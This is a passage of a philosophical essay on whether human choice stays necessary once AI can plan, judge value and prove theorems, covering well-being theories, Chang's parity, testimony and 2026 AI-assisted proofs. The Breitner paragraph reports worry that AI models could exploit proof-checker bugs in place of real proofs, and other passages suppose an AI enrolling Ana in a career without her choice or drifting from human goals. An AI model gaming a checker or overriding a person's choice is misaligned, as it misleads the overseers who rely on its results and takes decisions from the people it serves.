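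A better reply from defenders of the necessity view is that copies go out of date. Suppose each of a large number of yes-or-no tastes has a 10 per cent chance of flipping every year, as with Ana's feelings about hospital work. An AI that knew them all perfectly today and then stopped observing people would be right about 90 per cent of them after one year, 66 per cent after five and 55 per cent after ten, barely better than tossing a coin. A good simulation would predict some of the changes, but its makers could check those predictions only against what people went on to do.

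Planning would interfere with this check. Once the AI allocates goods according to its simulation, people no longer bargain, shop around or start rival firms, so they stop producing the behaviour that would reveal the simulation's errors. Their tastes would also develop differently from those of their simulated counterparts, who still live in a market. The Cosmos Institute essay similarly concludes that the plan would destroy the system the planner needs to model. An AI could avoid the problem by letting part of the economy run freely and learning from it. No one knows how large that part would have to be, but the people in it would be making real choices with real effects.

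### If AI agents trade with one another

A market also doesn't need human participants. Sugden (2024) observes that the adjustments Hayek described depend on agents who seek material gain and on rules that let newcomers enter a market. Software can seek gain, and the rules could admit it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give reasons why an economy run entirely by AI might stay partly decentralised. Signals take time to travel, which matters for a trading program and much more for a rover on Mars. Contracts also can't cover every contingency. Local AI agents would therefore sometimes need the authority to act on their own.

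Agents like these could find out a great deal without us. By competing, they could discover the cheapest way to ship copper, or which of two battery designs lasts longer, and their prices would reflect a shortage of tin at least as well as ours do. That is enough for N1. Something has to try things out, as with AlphaZero's chess, but it doesn't have to be human.

Whether the agents' prices would reflect human welfare depends on whom the agents were trading for. If they pursued goals of their own, a rise in the price of copper might mean only that they wanted more data centres. If they traded on behalf of people, they would need to know what those people valued. Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute have proposed AI intermediaries that would represent large groups of consumers and pay suppliers for the benefit they deliver, instead of by the hour or by subscription.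 The Cosmos Institute essay objects that each intermediary would have to turn a person's rough idea of a good life into measurable criteria, and that most people would never inspect the result. They would be choosing between rival theories of their own good, which may be harder than choosing between products. But people already pay for gym memberships they don't use, and an intermediary that paid gyms only when members got fitter might serve them better than their own purchases do.

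Suppose Ana and Tomás each had such an agent. The two agents could agree on a price for the piano in a fraction of a second. But Tomás would not have heard it played and Ana would not have heard about his pupils, so the agents would have to guess what it was worth to each of them. Good agents would notice this and pass the news on before closing the deal. Ana would then have to decide how much it mattered to her that children would be learning on her grandmother's piano.

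## Whether human choices settle what is good

When Ana decides how much it matters to her that children will learn on her grandmother's piano, she may be discovering something that was already true or making it true. An optimiser could in principle discover anything that is already true, so whether it could know what is good for Ana before she chooses depends on what makes something good for a person.

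The AI's career forecast predicts how satisfied Ana will be at fifty (7.8 for engineering, 6.9 for medicine). Anyone who treats it as settling what is good for her already assumes that satisfaction is the right standard. In *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, Plant (2025) observes that this standard is popular with social scientists but that philosophers have barely discussed it. Plant argues that judging lives by satisfaction amounts to asking whether people get what they want for their lives as a whole, and that only theories of this kind let individuals decide what makes their own lives go well.

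### If the good does not depend on us

Realists about value hold that some things are good whatever anyone thinks or wants. The boldest realists are non-naturalists. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains in *The despair of normative realism bot*, they believe that value judgements are true only if there are facts about value beyond the natural world, and that such facts exist. A hedonist can be a more modest realist. What gives Ana pleasure depends on her, but the hedonist holds that pleasure is good for her whether or not she thinks so.

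If realism is true, Ana's choice is at most evidence about what is good for her. A sufficiently capable AI could work out which career is better for her without relying on her choice, just as a doctor can measure her blood pressure. It would learn only her opinion by predicting that she will pick medicine. If it picked engineering for her and was right, she would lose only whatever value there may be in choosing.

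Even if realism is true, an AI might not discover the facts about value. There is no agreed account of how minds detect facts that lie beyond the natural world, and a superintelligence would have the same problem. It could improve on human moral judgements if they were already roughly right, but if they had no connection with the facts, greater intelligence might just produce more elaborate mistakes. Realism therefore leaves a role for inquiry into value, but the agent best placed to do it need not be human.

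Realism also fits some matters better than others. If you like vanilla ice cream and I like peanut butter, it would be odd to insist that one of us is mistaken. Shemmer (2011) reports in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that the philosopher James Griffin claimed it is only reasonable to desire what is desirable, valuable or good. That sounds right about cruelty but less so about ice cream, and a career seems to fall somewhere in between.

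### What Ana would want if she knew everything

Subjectivists hold that things are good for Ana because she wants them, but they usually add that her current wants can be a poor guide. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that the marriage would fail, and someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love it after one bite. Many subjectivists therefore appeal to *idealised preferences*, meaning what a person would want if they were fully informed and had reflected carefully.

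Peter Railton gave an influential version in 1986. On his account, what is good for Ana is what a fully and vividly informed Ana, who made no errors of reasoning, would want the actual Ana to want. Distinguishing the two Anas is useful because their needs can differ. The informed Ana would already know anatomy and have no use for a course in it, but she might want the actual Ana to take one.

This theory suits an optimiser. An AI with an accurate model of Ana could add all the relevant information to the model and predict what a fully informed Ana would recommend. The answer would still depend on Ana's psychology, but she wouldn't have to do anything. If the AI predicted that she would choose medicine but that her informed self would recommend engineering, it could conclude that she was about to make a mistake.

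David Enoch objects that subjectivists have no good reason to idealise people's desires. In Sobel's account of the objection, Enoch compares desires to a watch. Putting in a fresh battery makes sense because the correct time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the correct time, any reading would be right and the battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, it is unclear why they need improving. If they do need improving, they seem to track something independent of her, as realists believe.

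Sobel replies that information helps people understand their options more accurately. Someone testing which ice cream you like best would cleanse your palate between flavours and vary the order, without assuming that there is a right answer apart from your taste. This is a good defence of giving Ana more information, but a weaker one of the other improvements that philosophers sometimes add, such as calm, empathy or consistency, because these change how she responds to an option as well as what she knows about it.

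### No single informed viewpoint

Sobel himself had raised a different problem for these theories in 1994. The writer Gwern outlines the argument in a forum post, *Against utilitarianism*. To advise Ana, her informed self has to know what both careers are like. Descriptions may leave out things that people learn only by experience, so the informed self has to live both lives. If she lives them one after the other, she starts her engineering career with memories of decades on the wards, which the actual Ana would not have. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she may judge the careers differently in each life, and there then has to be some way to decide between her judgements.

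Gwern replies that the argument requires a judge who never errs. No way of making decisions meets that standard, so a judge who is usually right should be enough. One thesis that Gwern cites suggests comparing lives in pairs and accepting a rough ranking, and another argues that a judge can assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person who lives it. These replies work if the two judgements differ because one is mistaken. But both might be free of mistakes and differ because each career has made Ana a different person.

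According to Norlin's (1995) review of *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Connie Rosati presses this point. Eating liquorice ice cream instead of peach doesn't change which tastes you end up with. But someone deciding whether to become more attentive to other people's feelings or stay blind to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they had no stable personality from which to prefer either. Rosati also argues that what is good for people must connect with what they care about. If Ana hated chocolate, she wouldn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary Ana who loved chocolate wanted her to.

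Norlin answers that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, and that her objections do not touch theories with more modest demands, such as knowing everything Ana is *capable* of knowing. This is a fair reply, but a modestly informed adviser can still face the problem of different judges. Suppose the AI predicts not only how Ana would rate the life she leads, but also how she would rate the other one:

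| | Life as a doctor | Life as an engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's ratings if she becomes a doctor | 6.9 | 5.5 |
| Ana's ratings if she becomes an engineer | 6.0 | 7.8 |

The original forecast compared 6.9 with 7.8, the ratings Ana would give her life in each of two possible futures. In each future, she would prefer the life she has. To declare engineering better, the AI has to assume that she would use the scale the same way in both, and that her judgment is more trustworthy in the one where she is happier. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist describes the reverse case, in which you will prefer being unmarried if you marry and married if you don't. He argues that we risk contradicting ourselves if we let both people's preferences settle which of two lives is better for them and their desires settle whether a life is good for them.

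These cases count against an AI's claim to have discovered the single best life for Ana. They don't yet show that she should be the one to choose, because there is no single informed version of Ana whose judgment could stand for hers, and the actual, uninformed Ana may have no special authority either.

### Humanity's extrapolated wishes

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

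Gwern points out that the proposal resembles the theories Sobel attacked, so the same objections may apply. A commenter on the post sees an important difference, because an AI might consult the informed versions of people to find out which ethical theory is right without assuming that a good life is whatever those versions approve of. The informed versions might then all become realists and return the question to philosophy.

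The proposal protects the agency of humanity as a whole, and only in an imagined form. Ana would contribute one of about eight billion starting points. If extrapolated humanity agreed that adults should choose their own careers, she would still choose hers, but the AI could discover that agreement without asking her.

### Someone still has to choose how to idealise

Carlsmith, who is sympathetic to idealised preferences, argued in 2021 that they can't do what their defenders hope. He imagines a robot with "maximise paperclips" written in a slot in its design. Engineers could make it much more intelligent and check that the slot still contained the same goal. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and half-formed principles that idealising is supposed to turn into a consistent set of values. So telling the AI to leave Ana's values unchanged doesn't help, because on this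 theory her values are whatever the idealising produces.

The results may depend heavily on the procedure. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a novel that contains no falsehoods turns altruists into egoists. An altruist deciding whether the egoist he would become is a wiser version of himself could describe the book's effect as either insight or brainwashing. In another example, Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light whose value the ordinary Carlsmith can't understand, and it thinks creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether this version of himself has seen something precious or gone mad.

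He considers three ways to pick the right procedure. The first is to look for one that is best whatever the person thinks. Full information is the most plausible candidate, but a fully informed person might still not know how to weigh loyalty against fairness. The second is to use whatever procedure the person now favours. But people are often as torn about procedures as about anything else, and telling them to use their favourite is then like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it. The third is to use the procedure that their idealised self would favour. This is circular, and nearly any procedure would pass. Someone brainwashed into loving paperclips, for example, might later approve of the brainwashing, believing that it helped them see what is good.

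Defenders can hope that most reasonable procedures will lead to similar results, and Carlsmith grants that they often might. Almost none of his possible idealised selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. But on some matters the results may depend on which books a person reads first, or even on the weather. Even if every procedure gave the same result, he thinks a person could still reject it. When a friend was distressed that his own idealised self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith answered that nothing obliged him to obey such a self. Carlsmith concludes that people have to create part of their values by choosing, though he admits he has no worked-out account of what makes such choices more than arbitrary.

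Suppose the AI finds that a simulated Ana recommends medicine if she learns about medicine first, and engineering if she learns about engineering first. The AI then has to choose an order. If it chooses engineering first and reports that her informed self recommends engineering, it has picked her career while appearing to discover what she wants. It could instead predict which order she would prefer, but if that preference varied from one day to the next, the AI would have to choose which day's preference to follow.

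Carlsmith's argument shows that somebody has to choose, but that could be the AI's developers. The reason to leave the choice to Ana is that, under subjectivism, the standard for her life must be her own, and a standard that depends on the developers' choice of procedure is partly theirs. The argument therefore supports preserving each person's agency, but only if realism is false and only where reasonable procedures give different answers.

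### Value from the standpoint of agents

Constructivists agree that value depends on us, but they think it comes from the point of view of a creature that has to act for reasons. Christine Korsgaard thinks that when people decide which of their conflicting impulses to follow, they make themselves into unified agents. She argues that anyone who does this is committed to valuing their own rational nature, and therefore everyone else's. If she is right, agents are bound by rational and moral norms in roughly the way that chess players are bound by the rules of chess.

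Sharon Street shares the starting point but denies that agency alone commits anyone to particular values. On her view, what is good for Ana follows from the values Ana already has, by standards that are part of valuing anything at all. Suppose someone says she has an overwhelming reason to become a doctor and knows that medical school is the only way, but sees no reason to attend. Street would deny that she really thinks she has a reason to become a doctor.

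On Street's theory, an AI could find contradictions among Ana's values and work out what follows from them, probably better than she could. It would have to work from her standpoint, but it wouldn't need her to choose, at least until her values no longer settled the question or she revised them. On Korsgaard's theory, an AI that picked for Ana would leave her without an action of her own. If the AI was also an agent in Korsgaard's sense, it would be committed to valuing her rational nature and couldn't treat her career as just another variable to optimise.

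Enoch's best-known objection to such theories is that agency may be as optional as chess. He imagines a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aim of making itself into one. When told that certain standards come with agency, it replies, "But why should I be an agent?" Someone who doesn't care about chess has no reason to follow its rules, and the shmagent seems no different. If it needs a reason to be an agent, that reason can't come from agency itself.

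Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, taking up or giving up any other activity is itself something that agents do. Even people who stop being agents, for example by taking steps to fall asleep, have to decide on this and carry it out as agents. Second, a person can step outside chess to ask whether it is worth playing, but a shmagent who asks whether there is reason to be an agent is already asking for reasons, as agents do. It therefore undermines its own position by joining the argument.

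This works against an opponent who wants to argue. But the rules of agency don't deserve obedience merely because nobody can question them from outside. A legal system that nobody can escape can still be unjust. Ferrero also leaves open whether any substantive moral rules follow from agency, and he accepts that beings wholly indifferent to agency can exist. A powerful optimiser might be one of them. It could enrol Ana in engineering without ever asking for a reason or giving one, and so without entering an argument it could lose.

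Ferrero's defence also applies to anything that acts on reasons and can discuss them. If an AI does this, its agency is as inescapable for it as Ana's is for her. So the argument from inescapability gives human beings no special place. Any special protection for people would have to come from Korsgaard's further step, the duty to value rational nature in others.

### Two careers, neither better nor equal

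The theories so far mostly assume that one career is better for Ana or that the two are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang rejects this assumption in *Hard Choices* (2017), which uses the example of a choice between law and philosophy. Her main tool is the *small-improvement argument*. Applied to Ana, it has four steps:

1. Considering everything that matters in a career for her, medicine is neither better nor worse than engineering.
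2. Medicine with a slightly safer contract is better than medicine without it.
3. Medicine with the safer contract is still not better than engineering.
4. If medicine and engineering were equally good, anything better than medicine would also be better than engineering. So they are not equally good.

If all this is true, medicine is not better than engineering, worse than it or equal to it. Yet Ana can compare them. Chang calls the remaining relation *parity*. Two options are on a par when they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. She expects to find parity where options are very different in kind but close in overall value. Unlike with equality, two options can each be on a par with a third without being on a par with each other. The improved and original medical careers are both on a par with engineering, but the improved one is better than the original.

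Parity would undermine the arithmetic behind S2, which gives each action a single number, V(a). Given any two numbers, either one is higher or they are equal. If careers can be on a par, no single number can represent what each is worth, and the subtraction V(h) − V(a*) is undefined. The AI could still truthfully tell Ana that its pick was no worse than hers, but hers would be no worse either.

The forecast of satisfaction at fifty, 7.8 against 6.9, counts in favour of engineering, and a large enough difference would settle the question. This difference doesn't rule out parity, because satisfaction at fifty is only one of the things that matter.

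### Ignorance and vagueness

Other explanations of the small-improvement argument give the AI a different role. They are easier to compare with numbers. Suppose medicine scores 9 for variety and 5 for security, engineering scores 5 and 9, and the safer contract raises the security of medicine to 5.4. The totals depend on how much weight variety gets, with the rest going to security:

| Weight on variety | Medicine | Medicine with safer contract | Engineering |
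|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 6.6 | 6.84 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.4 | 7.56 | 6.6 |

The safer contract raises medicine's score in every row, but engineering still scores higher at a weight of 0.4. For medicine to score higher in every row, its security score would have to rise above about 6.3.

On the *ignorance* view, one row is correct and Ana doesn't know which. Instead of judging that neither career is better, she should say only that she can't tell. A superintelligence might find the correct row, and her choice would then be a guess at something the AI knew.

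*Hard Choices* answers with cases in which people can hardly be ignorant. You taste lemon sorbet and apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but it still doesn't taste better than the sorbet. You are the authority on how things taste to you right now, so missing information doesn't explain why neither is better. Chang then argues that the same may be true of careers. The example is convincing for desserts, but Ana is much less of an authority on a career she hasn't begun, so some of her difficulty may well be ignorance. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) notes that only a minority of philosophers think ignorance explains *all* hard choices. Someone choosing between fighting in a war and caring for his mother might know exactly what each would achieve and still find neither better.

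On the *vagueness* view, which John Broome defends, "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. No fact determines which row is correct, so the AI would have nothing further to discover. It could pick a row as legitimately as someone could decide that having fewer than 10,000 hairs counts as bald. Chang objects that Ana could then rationally choose her career by tossing a coin, which seems wrong to Chang.

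A defender of vagueness can reply that people dislike deciding by coin flip because the stakes are high. Wang, who shares much of Chang's view, thinks it is appropriate to pick arbitrarily between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, even if neither is better and they are not equally good. If that is right, people's dislike of coin flips is poor evidence for parity. The small-improvement argument still makes a strong case that a single score can leave out something important, but it doesn't show that parity is the right explanation.

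### Creating a reason by committing

If two careers are on a par, Chang thinks Ana can commit to one rather than just pick it. Chang distinguishes *given* reasons, which come from facts outside our will, from *will-based* reasons, which people create. When the given reasons are on a par, Ana can commit to some feature of one career, such as the variety of medicine. Her commitment gives her a new reason to become a doctor, and medicine may now be what she has most reason to choose.

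Unlike a promise, a commitment in this sense needs nobody else's acceptance, and Ana can withdraw it the next moment. People can create reasons only where the given reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody can make murder reasonable by committing to it. Ana could instead *drift* into engineering because it is easy or pleases her parents. Drifting, which Chang says is common in law schools, is also rational, but it creates no new reason.

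Chang argues that commitment can't be reduced to belief, desire or intention. It involves willing something to be a reason, and anyone who does this presupposes that it can succeed. Critics may doubt that this shows it can succeed, since people can presuppose things that are false. They may also wonder how a reason can have much force if Ana can create it at will and cancel it a moment later. Wang accepts a more cautious claim, that people with no preference can form one by deliberating, without learning any new facts. Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his mother, could remake himself in this way. This claim is enough for a version of the necessity argument, even if people can't create reasons by willing them.

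### An AI that predicts the commitment

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang imagines a career app that reports how people like the user have done as lawyers and as graphic designers, and she would welcome such help. She does not want to ban machines that make decisions for people, and she expects them to spread whatever critics say. She proposes that these machines recognise hard choices and bring people in to make them. According to the Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, a grant for AI safety research is funding her work on this idea.

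In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, Chang compares AI to well-meaning parents who want their child to become a doctor, marry a particular person and live in a particular city. Even if none of these choices is bad, a child who always followed the parents' wishes would give up some rational agency and become the person the parents wanted.

An AI could try to avoid this by predicting what Ana would commit to and giving her that. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's reply that machines can predict how people would commit, but human and machine values will diverge unless people actually commit. Suppose the AI correctly predicts that Ana will commit to medicine on Monday, and enrols her on Sunday. On Chang's view, it has given her the right career for a reason that doesn't exist yet. Perfectly simulating Ana doesn't solve the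 problem. In the case of the piano, a simulated copy's judgement could at least show what the living Ana would accept. But a commitment creates a reason for whoever makes it, so if the copy commits to medicine, the copy gains a reason to become a doctor and Ana does not.

This is the strongest case so far for N2 in its narrowest form. There is no fact about which career Ana has most reason to choose until she commits. Her commitment may create that fact, and only she could have created it.

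The practical loss is harder to identify. Suppose the AI enrols Ana in engineering instead. The careers were on a par, so it hasn't given her a worse one, and she can still commit to the security of engineering once there. She has lost the chance to make medicine the better choice, but since she never did so, nobody can point to a reason that the AI ignored. Someone who accepts S3 may conclude that little has gone wrong. Anyone who objects more strongly has to hold that it matters who makes the commitment first, or that people commit less fully to lives others have picked for them. Experiments could test the second claim, which is about psychology.

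Chang's proposal also depends on machines that can recognise hard choices. Wang argues that current AI agents can't, because their designers build them to optimise. An agent that adds up weighted scores always finds a winner or a tie. An agent that instead keeps every option unless another beats it on all counts would keep too many. Given a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, it would keep both, since the cake is better in at least one respect. Wang suggests giving an AI many sets of weights, like the rows in Ana's table. If the same career came out ahead under every set, the AI would recommend it. Otherwise, it would tell her that the choice was hard. Wang has not tested this, and people would still have to decide which weights were reasonable.

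Wang also criticises Chang for not specifying which kinds of AI she means or what goes wrong when they miss a hard choice. Handing every such choice to a person would make self-driving cars useless and dangerous, because a car constantly has to trade one person's risk against another's. An AI might instead resolve hard choices itself by revising its own goals. Wang doubts that current systems can do this as people do, and worries that an AI with this ability might drift away from human goals. But even if a superintelligence could commit, it would create reasons for itself and couldn't commit on Ana's behalf, any more than her parents could.

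Ana therefore has a role that greater intelligence alone couldn't take over, but only when her options are on a par. A better planner would probably remove some of these cases by showing that one option was clearly worse than it looked. But it might also leave her with more hard choices than before if it found twenty excellent careers she had never heard of, each good in its own way.

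## Knowing and understanding what a machine has found out

When Ana commits to medicine, she may create a new reason, but the pattern of the prime numbers does not depend on what anyone chooses. The necessity view is therefore harder to defend in science and mathematics. If a machine can establish such facts on its own, human choice seems unnecessary there, unless knowing a fact takes more than having it stored on a computer.

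According to N2, some knowledge requires the people concerned to do the choosing, testing and judging themselves. In science, those are the people who are supposed to end up knowing. If a machine has done all the work, can Ana know what it found, and can she understand it?

### Knowledge as an achievement

A student who guesses that a theorem is true, and happens to be right, doesn't know that it is true. Virtue epistemologists explain why by comparing knowledge to skilled performance. Ernest Sosa's usual example is an archer, whose shot is *apt* if it hits the target because of the archer's skill. A skillful shot that hits only because two gusts of wind cancelled each other out is not apt. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), Sosa defines knowledge as apt belief, meaning belief that is true because of the believer's competence. In *Achieving Knowledge* (2010), John Greco similarly treats knowledge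 as a success we can credit to the knower's own abilities.

On this account, knowledge always requires somebody's abilities, which is close to N1, but those abilities need not be human. The account also seems to support N2, because if the machine supplied all the ability, the machine gets the credit, and Ana has a true belief but not knowledge.

That would also rule out most of what people know, because they learn most of it from others. Jennifer Lackey (2007) describes a visitor who steps off a train in Chicago and asks the first passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. The visitor then knows the way, though the passer-by deserves nearly all the credit. Greco replies that credit can be shared, as when a footballer scores by tapping in a brilliant pass. The visitor earns some credit because he chose a sensible person to ask and would have noticed an absurd answer.

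Ana can know a machine's results in the same way, as long as she can tell a reliable machine from an unreliable one. She remains part of the process, but only because she has to do very little.

### Whether judging is something people do

Some philosophers think Ana does more than that whenever she makes up her mind. Matthew Boyle (2011) argues that holding a belief is itself an exercise of reason, not a product that reasoning leaves behind. On his view, this is why we can ask people to justify what they believe. In her earlier work, Hieronymi compares believing something to having answered a question for oneself. You could raise your arm to earn €100, but you couldn't believe that a proof is correct to earn €100, because the money has no bearing on whether it is.

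Sosa's *Judgment and Agency* (2015) also treats judgement as an action. Sosa imagines an eye test in which the letters shrink until you think you are only guessing, yet you keep answering correctly. Your eyes are still reliable, but you have stopped judging. To judge, you would have to try to answer competently and be ready to say nothing if the risk of error seemed too high.

Hilary Kornblith objects, in *On Reflection* (2012), that most beliefs form without any agency. You look out of the window and believe it is raining, without doing anything that deserves to be called judging. Animals acquire beliefs in the same way. Kornblith thinks reflection doesn't change this, since it also depends on processes that we neither observe nor control. People are also often wrong about their own reasons. When Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to compare four identical pairs of stockings, the shoppers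 tended to choose the pair on the far right and then said they chose it for its quality.

Kornblith seems right about the moment a belief forms. But scientists also decide which experiment to run, whether to repeat it and when to publish, and everyone would count these as actions. The case for N1 is safer if it rests on inquiry and leaves open whether believing is an act.

Machines can now do much of the work of inquiry. According to a note in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), a paper on the history of checking proofs, Anthropic's AI model Claude helped with the literature search, drafting and checking, and other language models reviewed the drafts. The human author claims only the argument, the judgements and any errors. This fits Hieronymi's view that whoever settles a question is answerable for the answer.

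### Being told and understanding

Alison Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, argues that understanding why something is true is harder to get from other people than knowing that it is true. Her example is Eleanor, who asks a trustworthy friend whether eating meat is wrong and accepts the answer that it is. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong. But Hills thinks that to understand why, Eleanor would need abilities that her friend's word doesn't give her: to explain why in her own words, to draw the conclusion from the reasons, and to do the same in similar cases.

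Mathematics offers a cleaner test than meat. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an announcement by the startup Physical Superintelligence, describes a dial whose reading depends on four switches, each set to 0 or 1:

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

The *influence* of a switch is the change in the reading when someone flips it, squared and averaged over all 16 settings. If a friend tells Ana that switch 4 has the most influence, she knows that it does. Now suppose the 0.5 becomes 0.05. Her friend's answer is no longer useful, but someone who understands the dial can work out the new one. Switch 4 now always moves the reading by 0.05, so its influence is 0.0025. Switch 3 moves it by 0.1, so its influence is 0.01. Switch 1 moves it by 0.2, but only in the half of the settings where switch 2 is on, so its influence is 0.04/2 = 0.02. By the same reasoning, switch 2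 also has an influence of 0.02, so switches 1 and 2 now tie for the most influence.

A reader who followed that calculation has gained some understanding from somebody else's explanation. Teaching can therefore pass on understanding, though it is hard to do so by assertion alone, and nobody can replace the learner's own effort. However intelligent a machine is, it can't understand the dial for Ana, just as it can't get fit for her, so N2 is true of understanding almost by definition. The spectator's best answer is that she may not need to understand the dial. If she only wants correct answers, she can ask the machine again each time somebody changes the dial.

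### People with machines, or machines alone

Paul Humphreys (2009), in *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods*, distinguishes two scenarios. In the *hybrid scenario*, people do science with the help of machines, so the methods and results have to suit human minds at some point. In the *automated scenario*, machines do the science by themselves and human limitations stop mattering. In the hybrid scenario, people have to evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities, a problem Humphreys calls the "anthropocentric predicament".

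People who hold the spectator view expect the automated scenario. For mathematics, *Epistemic Value of Proof* describes, but does not endorse, the simple argument that if correctness is the ultimate goal of a proof, then automated systems that can guarantee correctness are the ideal provers. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, deny that correctness is the only goal. They distinguish *logical* proofs, which a machine can check step by step, from *intelligible* proofs, which people can grasp and build on. A logical proof used to come with an intelligible one, because nobody could write an enormously complicated valid proof without first having the ideas behind it. AI can now produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that such a proof gives an answer to a problem without solving it.

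Three results from the autumn of 2026 show how far the two have come apart:

| | Riemann hypothesis | Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the proof | Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, with Claude | PSI's research system, running an Anthropic model | An internal OpenAI model |
| Who checked it | Several proof-checking programs, run by volunteers | A proof-checking program, then specialists | A proof-checking program, then five outside experts |
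| Who accepted it | The communities that maintain the proof-checking software | One of the two people who posed the conjecture, among others | The five experts |
| Who understood it | Nobody by 22 November | Specialists at Stanford and MIT | Experts were still working on this in late November |

### The Riemann hypothesis

Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 sets a tight limit on how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge directed the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made an important suggestion near the end. On 20 November he released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem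 in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

Mathematicians accepted the proof a day later without having read it. Their reasons appear in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which answers four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had recently proposed for such cases:

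- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Yes, because it was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
- Does the code compile? Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
- Does it prove that statement and not some other one? Two independent tools compared the statements and found them identical.
- Is the proof valid? Several checkers by different programmers accepted it.

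The last question had become more pressing during the year. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and people began to worry that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner has not seen an AI do this unless somebody asked it to. Even so, he built a checker that comes with a proof that it can't accept false proofs, and it was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

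So mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true, and Greco could credit part of that success to their skill in choosing and testing the checkers. But two days after the proof's release, nobody had understood it, according to KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026). In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranks the proof as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced the same day. He expects digesting it to take some time, though people can at least ask Alpöge about it.

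*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) also describes a human attempt. On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. People could read this proof, but anyone who only wanted to know whether a proof was correct would have done better to trust the other one, which nobody could read.

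### A proof that people worked through

According to the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, if the reading of a dial like the one above varies much at all, some switch must have a noticeable influence on it, however many switches there are. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis cared about this because a quantum computer's chance of answering yes to a question about a string of bits is such a dial. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer can imitate the quantum one by reading the most influential bit, then the most influential one that remains, and so on until the chance of a yes hardly varies. A quantum computer therefore couldn't answer yes-or-no questions about random strings with exponentially fewer looks at the bits than an ordinary computer needs.

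PSI's system had a complete proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture on the third day of its run. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), Aaronson admits that he has not understood the proof and is no longer an expert on his own conjecture. He believes the proof because Lean has verified it and human experts, including Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, have gone through it. Those four have already written an exposition of it.

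This is what we would expect from Hills's account. Aaronson knows on other people's word, the four experts understand, and readers of their exposition can come to understand with some work. Understanding did pass from a machine's output to people, but it passed first to people who had nearly got there themselves, since the same four had proved a special case in August. An AI that explained its proofs well might help less prepared readers understand them, if they still had the time. Aaronson says he is fatigued by so many solutions and wonders when, if ever, anyone will digest them all.

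### Whether the theorem is the right one

In October 2026 OpenAI announced proofs about quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. The first showed that the theory exists as a consistent piece of mathematics. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026; roughly, "Has OpenAI made up for Chen Ning Yang's old regret?"), OpenAI gave each of its three main discoveries that month a team of outside experts, whom it called shepherds. Their job was to understand and verify the proof, explain it readably, check what it drew from earlier work and decide how to release the material.

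The Yang–Mills team reported on 25 November in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The team says that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but that it was harder to determine whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI offered as a test was slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory at all, so the team wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The team also found that OpenAI's material did not properly credit the earlier work it builds on.

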